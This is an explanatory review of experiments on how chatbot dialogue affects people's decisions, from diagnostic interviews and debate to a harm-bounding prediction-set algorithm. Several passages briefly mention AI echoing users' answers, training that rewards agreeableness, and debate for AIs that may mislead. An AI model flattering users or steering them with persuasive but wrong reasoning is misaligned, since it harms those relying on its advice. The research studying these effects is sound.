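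The AMIE study provides some evidence from real patients. Because AMIE updated its list of diagnoses after every message, Brodeur and colleagues could track its accuracy through each conversation. In the 55 conversations where the top diagnosis on AMIE's final list was right, the list improved as AMIE asked more questions. In the others, the list was about as accurate at the end as at the start. Grouping the conversations by their final result accounts for some of this difference.

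AMIE's confidence rose in both groups of conversations, and its uncertainty at the end did not distinguish one group from the other. A chatbot that sounds more confident after 20 questions than after five may therefore be no closer to the truth.

Longer answers from the patient may not help the doctor. *PCP-Bot* (Ananda Rao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a voice chatbot in simulated interviews before a visit. Clinicians tended to find the chatbot's summary less relevant when the patient had talked more (a correlation of −0.39). They preferred longer summaries, so the amount they had to read was probably not the problem.

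### The person commits to a view first

Good questions don't prevent people from anchoring on the chatbot's first suggestion. A simple remedy is to make them write down their own answer before they see the chatbot's.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to identify findings in X-rays with help from an AI. Some gave a provisional answer before they saw the AI's, while others saw it straight away. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Answering first did not lengthen the task.

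Committing first therefore replaced some anchoring on the AI with anchoring on oneself. Whether that helps depends on who is usually right when the two disagree. Suppose a question has two options, the AI is right in a share *q* of disagreements, and the person follows it in a share *f* of them, regardless of whether it is right. Then

**accuracy in disagreements = (1 − *q*) + *f*(2*q* − 1)**

If committing first lowers *f* from 60% to 50%, accuracy falls by 4 points when *q* is 70% and rises by 4 points when *q* is 30%. Committing first would help a specialist who knows more than the AI, but it could make a layperson with a good AI less accurate. In the structured trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's assessment first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first.

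In that trial, the AI's second opinion also tended to echo the answers that doctors had typed into the chat. A person who forms her own answer first should therefore record it where the model can't see it, ask for the model's answer, and then compare the two. This would keep the second opinion more independent, but no experiment seems to have tested whether it improves people's decisions.

Other designs make people think without always requiring them to commit to an answer first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people choose ingredient swaps that would lower the carbohydrate in a meal. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait for the suggestion or click to request it. These obstacles reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations. People gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced it most,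 which would discourage a company from offering them. The obstacles were also more helpful to people who enjoy thinking hard.

An AI can also phrase its reasoning as a question. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 204 people judge whether arguments were logically sound. People did better when the AI asked a question that pointed towards the flaw than when it explained the flaw. For the woman with the headache, the chatbot might ask whether a migraine would normally reach its worst within a minute. But the AI in the experiment was always right. A question based on a wrong assumption could mislead people just as easily, and they might then think of the conclusion as their own.

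### The AI presents disagreement

A person with one persuasive adviser has to find the flaws in its argument herself, while in a debate a second adviser does this for her.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) compared debate with consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Judges answered two-option questions about a long story that they could not read. In debates, two people who had read the story argued for opposite answers and supported them with quotations. In consultancies, one such person argued for an assigned answer, which was right half the time. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter.

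In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used language models instead of human debaters on the same kind of task. Human judges were right 88% of the time after an AI debate, compared with 60% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive also made judges more accurate, which suggests that a true answer is easier to argue for than a false one when an opponent can object.

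Debate has not always improved people's accuracy. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) that reading an argument and a counter-argument for each answer did not make people more accurate. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, reading arguments for both answers before the conversation had no clear effect on overall accuracy.

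The comparison with consultancy is also a poor guide to how debate would compare with ordinary chatbots. Judges have no reason to defer to a consultant that is right half the time, but people could score 90% by copying a chatbot that is right 90% of the time. If they watched a debate instead, they would hear a case for the wrong answer every time. Debate is more promising where the AI is unreliable or may have a motive to mislead.

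The reading task also suits debate unusually well because it has exactly two answers, one of them right, and a quotation can settle many disputes. The woman with the headache has at least five possible diagnoses and no text to consult. The closest substitute for a quotation is an observation she can make herself, such as whether her neck is stiff, so a medical debate would need to point her towards these.

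Structured deliberation makes the person one of the two sides in a discussion. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version built for graduate admissions. The person and the AI each give their view on every aspect of an application, such as grades or research experience. They then discuss the aspects they disagree on, and either can change its view before the person makes the final decision. People relied on this AI more appropriately, and decided more accurately, than people who used a conventional AI that explained its predictions.

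This evaluation was exploratory, and nobody's admission depended on it. The method also requires a decision that divides neatly into parts. A pension choice might divide into cost, risk and access to the money, but the right response to a sudden headache may depend on one fact that neither the person nor the AI has thought to list.

### When explanations increase overreliance

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, a study of 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, both right and wrong, though many designers expect explanations to help people catch an AI's errors. People relied less on wrong answers when the model also showed its sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

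Sources and contradictions give the reader something to check. A fluent explanation often doesn't, and people may treat its fluency as evidence. As models improve, visible contradictions will become rarer but some wrong answers will remain, so sources will probably stay useful for longer. Sources help only if people open them and can judge what they find, and online research made Recchia's participants more confident even in wrong answers.

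Letting people ask about an AI's explanations can make overreliance worse. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju had people judge loan applications with help from an AI. Some could explore its reasons on a dashboard, and others could ask about them in a conversation. Both groups relied on the AI too much, and people whose conversation was powered by a language model did so even more. The researchers suspect that the explanations made people feel they understood the AI better than they did.

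Rahman and colleagues review this research and find that conversation improved appropriate reliance in some studies and led to overreliance on wrong advice in others. The subject of the conversation may explain part of the difference. In the admissions study, the AI pointed out where it and the person disagreed. In the loan study, people mostly asked about the AI's reasons for its own answer, so they heard more of the case for that answer. But the two experiments differed in many other ways, and nobody has compared both kinds of conversation on the same task.

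### Longer talk that earned less

The designs so far change the interface or the instructions. A developer can also train the model to lead people to better decisions, which requires a way to score decisions.

*Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration*, presented in 2024, provides three tasks in which an assistant and a user earn a reward based on how good their final plan is. They assign reviewers to conference papers in one task and plan a day in a city in another. In the third, the assistant helps a group of friends agree on travel plans. The assistant can search through a lot of information, but it can't see the user's preferences and limits. Neither can find the best plan alone, so they have to share the relevant facts.

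Language models earned much lower rewards than human assistants, although their conversations were longer. This shows that the number of turns is a poor measure of how much useful information the two sides have exchanged. The extra length didn't necessarily cause the worse plans, because a model that asks vague questions or loses track of what the user has ruled out will both talk for longer and plan badly. The models are now several generations old.

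### Training for the result of the whole conversation

Developers usually train chat models on ratings of single replies. This can discourage the models from asking questions, because a rater who sees only one reply may prefer a full answer over a request for more facts, whose benefit appears only later in the conversation.

Wu, Galley and colleagues addressed this in *CollabLLM* (2025). To score a reply, they have a model play the user and continue the conversation several times. They then score the conversations that result:

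**reward for a reply = average over simulated continuations of (task result + interactivity rating − length penalty)**

The task result measures how well the conversation achieved the user's goal, such as correctly answering a maths problem. Another model rates how well the assistant engaged with the user. The length penalty grows with the amount of text, up to a limit, so that the assistant doesn't ask unnecessary questions.

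Suppose the chatbot can either tell the woman with the headache what it thinks at once or ask about her neck first. To use invented numbers, if it answers at once, 40% of the simulated continuations end with the right action, and the length penalty is 0.05. If it asks first, 70% do, and the penalty is 0.10. Leaving out the interactivity rating, the rewards are 0.35 and 0.60, so training would favour asking first.

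Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B (2024) in this way to create CollabLLM. In tests with simulated users, it did 18.5% better on average than the comparison models at document editing, coding and maths, and its interactivity ratings were 46.3% higher. Among 201 online workers who wrote documents with a model's help, those who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time.

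The study with people therefore covered writing, where users could judge the result. People know whether they like their own blog post, but they may be as satisfied with a wrong diagnosis as with a correct one. To train a medical adviser this way, a developer would need cases with known answers and simulated patients who behave like real ones, which the simulated patients in the Oxford trial did not. A model trained on unrealistic patients could learn to ask questions that work well with another model but badly with real patients.

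The choice of score is just as important. If a developer scored conversations by the user's approval at the end rather than by the task result, the same method could train a model to be agreeable over many turns instead of one.

*Found in Conversation* reports gains in the model's ability to solve the task, but people could still ignore or misread its answer.

A model trained to copy real consultations can also learn their faults. Before their trial, Tao and colleagues used simulated patients to compare PreA with a version given extra training on local primary care conversations. According to Basu, the version with extra training offered no diagnosis in 30% of cases and failed to suggest a needed test in 39%. The final version of PreA, which the team had designed with patients and clinicians, did better.

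### Features of helpful and harmful dialogue

The table includes some features from earlier sections. "People" means that an experiment or clinical study included human users, even if it did not measure real decisions.

| Feature of the dialogue | Helpful or harmful | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The AI asks for the facts before it advises | Helpful to doctors preparing for a visit; effect on decisions unknown | People |
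| The AI has to stop after ten exchanges instead of 20 | Harmful to diagnosis | Simulation |
| The person answers before seeing the AI's view | Mixed: less reliance on both right and wrong advice | People |
| The AI gives its view without seeing the person's answer | Probably helpful, as a more independent second opinion | Only argued |
| The person has to wait or click before advice appears | Helpful against overreliance, but unpopular | People |
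| Two sides debate a text they can quote | Usually helpful compared with one unreliable adviser | People |
| The AI and the person discuss the points on which they differ | Helpful in one exploratory study | People |
| The AI shows its sources | Helpful against wrong answers | People |
| The AI adds a fluent explanation with nothing to check | Harmful when the answer is wrong | People |
| The AI picks examples that fit the person's guess | Harmful | People |
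| Rejected options stay in the transcript | Harmful to the model's accuracy | Simulation |
| The developer trains the model on whole conversations | Helpful for writing, coding and maths; untested for high-stakes decisions | Simulation; people for writing only |
| The AI flags gaps and passes uncertain cases to a clinician | Probably helpful | Only argued |

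## An algorithm that limits harm across rounds

Changing the form of a dialogue can make good decisions more likely, but it doesn't limit how often the AI steers people away from right answers. In February 2026, Noorani and colleagues published an algorithm that sets such a limit, on average over many cases, by controlling the lists of possible answers that the AI shows. Their experiments didn't test whether people decide better with the algorithm than they would without AI.

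### Two lists and two kinds of error

On each turn, the person lists the answers they consider possible, and the AI replies with a prediction set, a short list of possible answers built to contain the true one at a chosen rate. Either side can add a message. After the conversation, the true answer becomes known, and the algorithm adjusts itself before the next case.

Take a conversation of one turn. The woman with the sudden headache thinks she has a migraine or a tension headache, and the chatbot replies with migraine or bleeding around the brain. Whether the reply helped depends on the truth:

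| True cause | On her list | On the chatbot's list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migraine | Yes | Yes | The chatbot keeps her right answer |
| Tension headache | Yes | No | Counterfactual harm |
| Bleeding around the brain | No | Yes | Complementarity |
| Sinusitis | No | No | Complementarity error |

Counterfactual harm therefore means that the AI's list omits a true answer that was on the person's list. Complementarity means that the AI's list supplies a true answer that was missing from the person's. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, defined both for a single turn. If Y is the truth, H the person's list and C the AI's list, they require that

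- the chance that Y is missing from C, given that Y is in H, is below ε;
- the chance that Y is in C, given that Y is not in H, is at least 1 − δ.

The user chooses ε and δ, the tolerated rates of the two errors.

To build its list, the AI gives every possible answer a probability. The answer's score is 1 minus that probability, so plausible answers have low scores. The algorithm then applies two thresholds. It keeps an answer from the person's list if the score is no higher than τ, and adds a new answer if the score is no higher than λ. Suppose τ is 0.80 and λ is 0.75. With invented probabilities, the chatbot's list in the example comes about like this:

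| Cause | Probability | Score | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migraine | 55% | 0.45 | 0.80 (on her list) | Kept |
| Bleeding around the brain | 28% | 0.72 | 0.75 (not on her list) | Added |
| Tension headache | 12% | 0.88 | 0.80 (on her list) | Dropped |
| Sinusitis | 5% | 0.95 | 0.75 (not on her list) | Left out |

The 2025 paper proves that if the probabilities are correct, some pair of thresholds gives the shortest average list that meets both requirements.

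### From one turn to several

Both lists change over several turns, so users have to specify when an omission counts as an error. In both experiments, Noorani and colleagues counted a harm error if the AI's list omitted the truth on any turn while the person's latest list contained it. They counted a complementarity error if neither list contained the truth on the last turn. Each case could add at most one error of each kind.

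The thresholds stay the same throughout a case, but the AI's list can still change because its probabilities depend on the conversation so far. The person may stop at any moment, so the AI treats every turn as if it were the last.

Users can write other rules, as long as someone can check them once the truth is known. For example, a clinic could count harm only when the true answer is an emergency and the AI drops it.

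### How the thresholds move

After each case, the algorithm changes τ as follows:

**new threshold = old threshold + η × (error − target)**

The error is 1 if the case was harmful and 0 otherwise. The step size η sets how fast the threshold moves, and the target is the tolerated harm rate. If the result is below zero, the algorithm sets it to zero. The algorithm adjusts λ in the same way after complementarity errors, with a separate target.

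With a target of 0.05 and a step size of 0.1, a harmful case raises the threshold by 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, and a clean case lowers it by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so it takes 19 clean cases to undo the effect of one harmful case.

If the woman turns out to have a tension headache, τ rises from 0.80 to 0.895. If the next case were identical, the chatbot would keep tension headache on its list, because its score of 0.88 is below τ. After four cases without harm, however, τ would fall to 0.875 and the chatbot would drop tension headache again. The algorithm keeps tightening its lists until they cause harm, so the harm rate tends to settle near the target, and a clinic that sets a 5% target should expect a rate of about 5% rather than one well below it.

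### The guarantee and why it holds

For any number of cases T, the theorem limits the average harm:

**average harm ≤ target + (1 + η) / (ηT)**

Multiplying by T gives the number of harmful cases. With a step size of 0.1, that number can exceed the target share by at most 11:

| Cases | Limit on the harm rate | Harmful cases allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 12 |
| 100 | 16% | 16 |
| 1,000 | 6.1% | 61 |
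| 10,000 | 5.1% | 511 |

The guarantee allows 11 extra cases however many rounds there are, so it means little for one person with 20 questions but a lot for a hospital with 10,000 patients. The extra cases are needed because both thresholds start at zero, where the AI lists only answers that it considers certain, and only errors make the lists longer. A step size of 1 would reduce the allowance to two cases, but a single error would then raise the threshold by 0.95, so the lists would swing between very short and very long.

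The proof is bookkeeping. Each harmful case raises the threshold by η × (1 − target), and each clean case lowers it by at most η × target. After T cases, the threshold must therefore be at least

η × (number of harmful cases − target × T)

The threshold can never exceed 1 + η. No score is above 1, so once the threshold reaches 1, the AI keeps everything on the person's list, and harm is impossible until the threshold falls below 1 again. A threshold under 1 can't rise by as much as η in one step. The number of harmful cases therefore can't exceed target × T by more than (1 + η)/η.

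The guarantee doesn't depend on how the person thinks, so it holds even if she is tired, stubborn or bluffing. The agreement protocols, by contrast, need well-calibrated reports from both sides. The guarantee also doesn't require the cases to resemble each other or the AI's probabilities to be accurate, though with a poor model the algorithm has to use longer lists.

### Simulated doctors

In one of the two experiments, language models played both the doctor and the assistant, using cases from DDXPlus, a collection of synthetic patient records. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, played the doctor and was given the patient's age, sex and first symptoms. DeepSeek-Chat played the assistant and was given further clinical evidence. The doctor always kept a list of two diagnoses, and a conversation could last up to six turns.

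Both error rates settled near their targets. The simulated doctor abandoned more correct first guesses when Noorani and colleagues allowed more harm, and corrected more wrong ones when they required more complementarity.

The error rates behaved as the theorem predicts, but the doctor was simulated by a model, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how people would act. The model's instructions described the AI's suggestions as based on evidence the doctor lacked, and included the line "DO NOT stubbornly repeat your previous answer". They also allowed it to stop only if its likely diagnosis was on the AI's list. A model with these instructions would probably follow the list far more readily than a real doctor would.

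### Counting shapes with 50 people

The other experiment used human participants. Fifty online workers each completed 20 trials, 1,000 in total. In each trial:

1. The participant saw a cluttered image for one second and guessed how many triangles, squares or stars it contained, as a range of three whole numbers.
2. The AI, which had a heavily degraded copy of the image, showed its list of possible counts.
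3. The participant saw the image for another half-second and revised the range.
4. The AI updated its list, and the participant gave a final range.
5. The participant saw the right count.

The paper's main text gives the AI model as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its appendix gives Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

The researchers assigned participants in rotation to three versions of the algorithm. People took part one at a time, and everyone with the same version shared its thresholds, so one person's errors changed the lists that the next person with that version saw.

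| Version | Target for harm | Target for complementarity errors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 50% |
| C | 5% | 70% |

The error rates again settled at their targets, even though participants could differ in skill and in how much they trusted the AI. In version A, people whose initial range included the right count dropped it in 5.8% of trials without an AI harm error and 28.6% of trials with one. In version B, people whose initial range did not include the right count added it in 35.8% of trials when the AI supplied it and 3.1% when the AI did not.

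These gaps may exaggerate the AI's influence. An image with 45 overlapping shapes is hard for both the person and the AI. The AI is more likely to leave out the right count, and a person whose range includes it may have been lucky and be ready to change the range after a second look. If so, some people would have dropped the right count whatever the AI showed. The 28.6% is also based on few trials. Version A had about 340 trials, and 5% of those is 17, so the figure probably reflects about five dropped answers.

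Comparing the versions avoids the problem of hard images, because assignment to a version did not depend on image difficulty. People went from a right answer to a wrong one more often with version B, which allowed more harm, than with version A. They recovered from wrong answers more often with version A than with version C, which allowed more complementarity errors. This is the best evidence in the paper that the limits affect people's decisions, though each version had only 16 or 17 participants.

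All three groups had an AI, and the appendices describe no group with an ordinary assistant that lacked the limits. The experiment therefore can't show how much of people's gain came from the AI and how much came from looking at the image a second time. The second look may have added little, since people rarely found the right count when the AI hadn't listed it, but those images may have been the hardest.

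Participants exchanged number ranges with the AI over two turns, and nothing important depended on the count. The result may not apply to a conversation about treatment in which the AI also gives reasons.

### What the limit leaves open

The paper's lay summary describes a rule under which the AI "should never push a person to abandon a correct judgment". The theorem is weaker, because it limits only how often the AI's list omits a right answer. People can still drop a right answer that the AI kept, as they did in 5.8% of trials in version A. The limit also doesn't cover the AI's messages. Suppose the woman has a bleed and had listed it. If the chatbot also lists bleeding but writes that a migraine is almost certain, she may cross bleeding off, and the algorithm would record no harm.

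Lists can satisfy both limits and still be too long to be useful. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) gives an extreme example for a similar guarantee. An algorithm that ignores the data, shows every possible answer 95% of the time and shows nothing the other 5% would have an error rate of exactly 5%. To rule this out, the paper suggests also requiring the thresholds to do nearly as well in the long run as the best fixed threshold chosen in hindsight. The theorem for several turns has no such requirement and doesn't limit the length of the lists.

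The 2025 paper shows how much the list's length depends on the model. It also used DDXPlus, with lists from a rule-based system in place of a doctor's. These lists had about two diagnoses and included the correct one in 87% of cases. Combining them with GPT-5 raised this to 93% and shortened the average list to 1.65 diagnoses. With GPT-4o, the combined lists also reached 93% but averaged 3.14 diagnoses.

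Averaging over all cases creates another gap. If people have the right answer in only 20% of cases, a 5% harm rate allows the AI to drop it in a quarter of those. Cases where they never had it count as harmless, and each one lowers the threshold. In version C of the shape experiment, complementarity errors settled at 70% of trials, so people's revised ranges must have missed the right count at least that often. The 5% harm rate therefore probably amounted to a much larger share of the trials in which people had the right answer.

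The one-turn algorithm avoids this by changing τ only after cases in which the person held the truth. The same rule would work over several turns and would limit harm to 5% of those cases, plus the allowance of 11.

An overall limit on harm can be too loose for rare emergencies. Suppose 40 of 1,000 patients have a bleed, and a clinic counts harm only when the AI drops a bleed that the patient had listed. A 5% limit allows 50 + 11 = 61 such errors, more than the number of bleeds. A 0.4% limit still allows 4 + 11 = 15. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) measures how often harmful clinical actions occur among severe cases alone. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) looks for online algorithms whose guarantees hold within groups of cases as well as overall.

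The limit doesn't protect each individual either. If version A caused harm in 17 trials, ten of them could have fallen on one participant.

Finally, the algorithm needs the correct answer soon after each case, but in many high-stakes decisions no one ever finds it out. It also needs a fixed set of possible answers, so it can suit a diagnosis but not advice on whether to leave a marriage. Noorani and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended answers may require another way of expressing uncertainty.

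### How one-turn methods define and limit harm

In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) try to limit harm to the person's own choice. They study a system in which people must choose an answer from the AI's list. Harm occurs when someone who would have been right alone is wrong with the system.

If the list omits the correct answer, everyone who would have been right without the AI becomes wrong. Straitouri and colleagues assume that shortening a list never makes a right person wrong if the list still contains the correct answer. They can then use answers that people gave without the AI to estimate the harm before anyone uses the system. But no experiment can confirm this assumption, because it concerns what the same person would have done in two different situations. A weaker assumption about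 average success can be tested, but it gives only a range for the harm.

The multi-turn algorithm defines harm by the AI's list, so it does not need these assumptions. But this also means its guarantee no longer covers the choice itself, which matters most to the patient.

Straitouri and colleagues also found, in data from two studies with people, that lists that made people more accurate on average could cause more harm. A developer who sets a strict limit on harm may therefore have to give up some correct decisions elsewhere.

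There is better evidence that prediction sets can help people in a single turn. In a preregistered randomized trial, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024, *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*) found that people were more accurate with lists whose length reflected the AI's uncertainty than with fixed-length lists that contained the correct answer equally often. A long list can signal that the AI is unsure.

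A list may still leave out information that someone needs to make a decision. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that the link between such guarantees and people's goals is unclear. The list "migraine or bleeding" doesn't give the probability of a bleed, which the woman needs to choose between calling an ambulance and going to bed.

### When the truth is known for only some cases

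Two follow-ups from members of the same team deal with missing feedback in different problems. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI that acts by itself but can ask for help, for example from a clinician. The AI has to ask to find out whether help would have improved its answer, so the algorithm asks whenever help seems valuable enough, and also in a small random share of the other cases.

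The random requests let the algorithm estimate errors it would otherwise not detect. If it asks for help in 5% of the cases that look safe, each of those cases counts 20 times in the estimate. The limit applies to how often the algorithm fails to ask when help would have made a difference, so cases where help was unnecessary don't lower the rate. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash on four kinds of task, including diagnosis, the algorithm asked for help much less often than the model did when deciding for itself, and it missed useful help about as often or less often.

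A hospital could adapt this idea to chatbot advice by following up a random sample of the patients who stayed at home. The estimates would be noisy, because each missed bleed in the sample would represent many others, and the threshold would change sharply whenever the hospital found one.

*Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions* (Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that chooses which AI answers to send to a costly reviewer, who confirms or corrects them. The algorithm stays within the reviewing budget and limits the share of reviews that change nothing. It doesn't guarantee a limit on wrong answers that nobody reviews, because those errors are never discovered. Limiting them too would require checking some of the answers that look fine.
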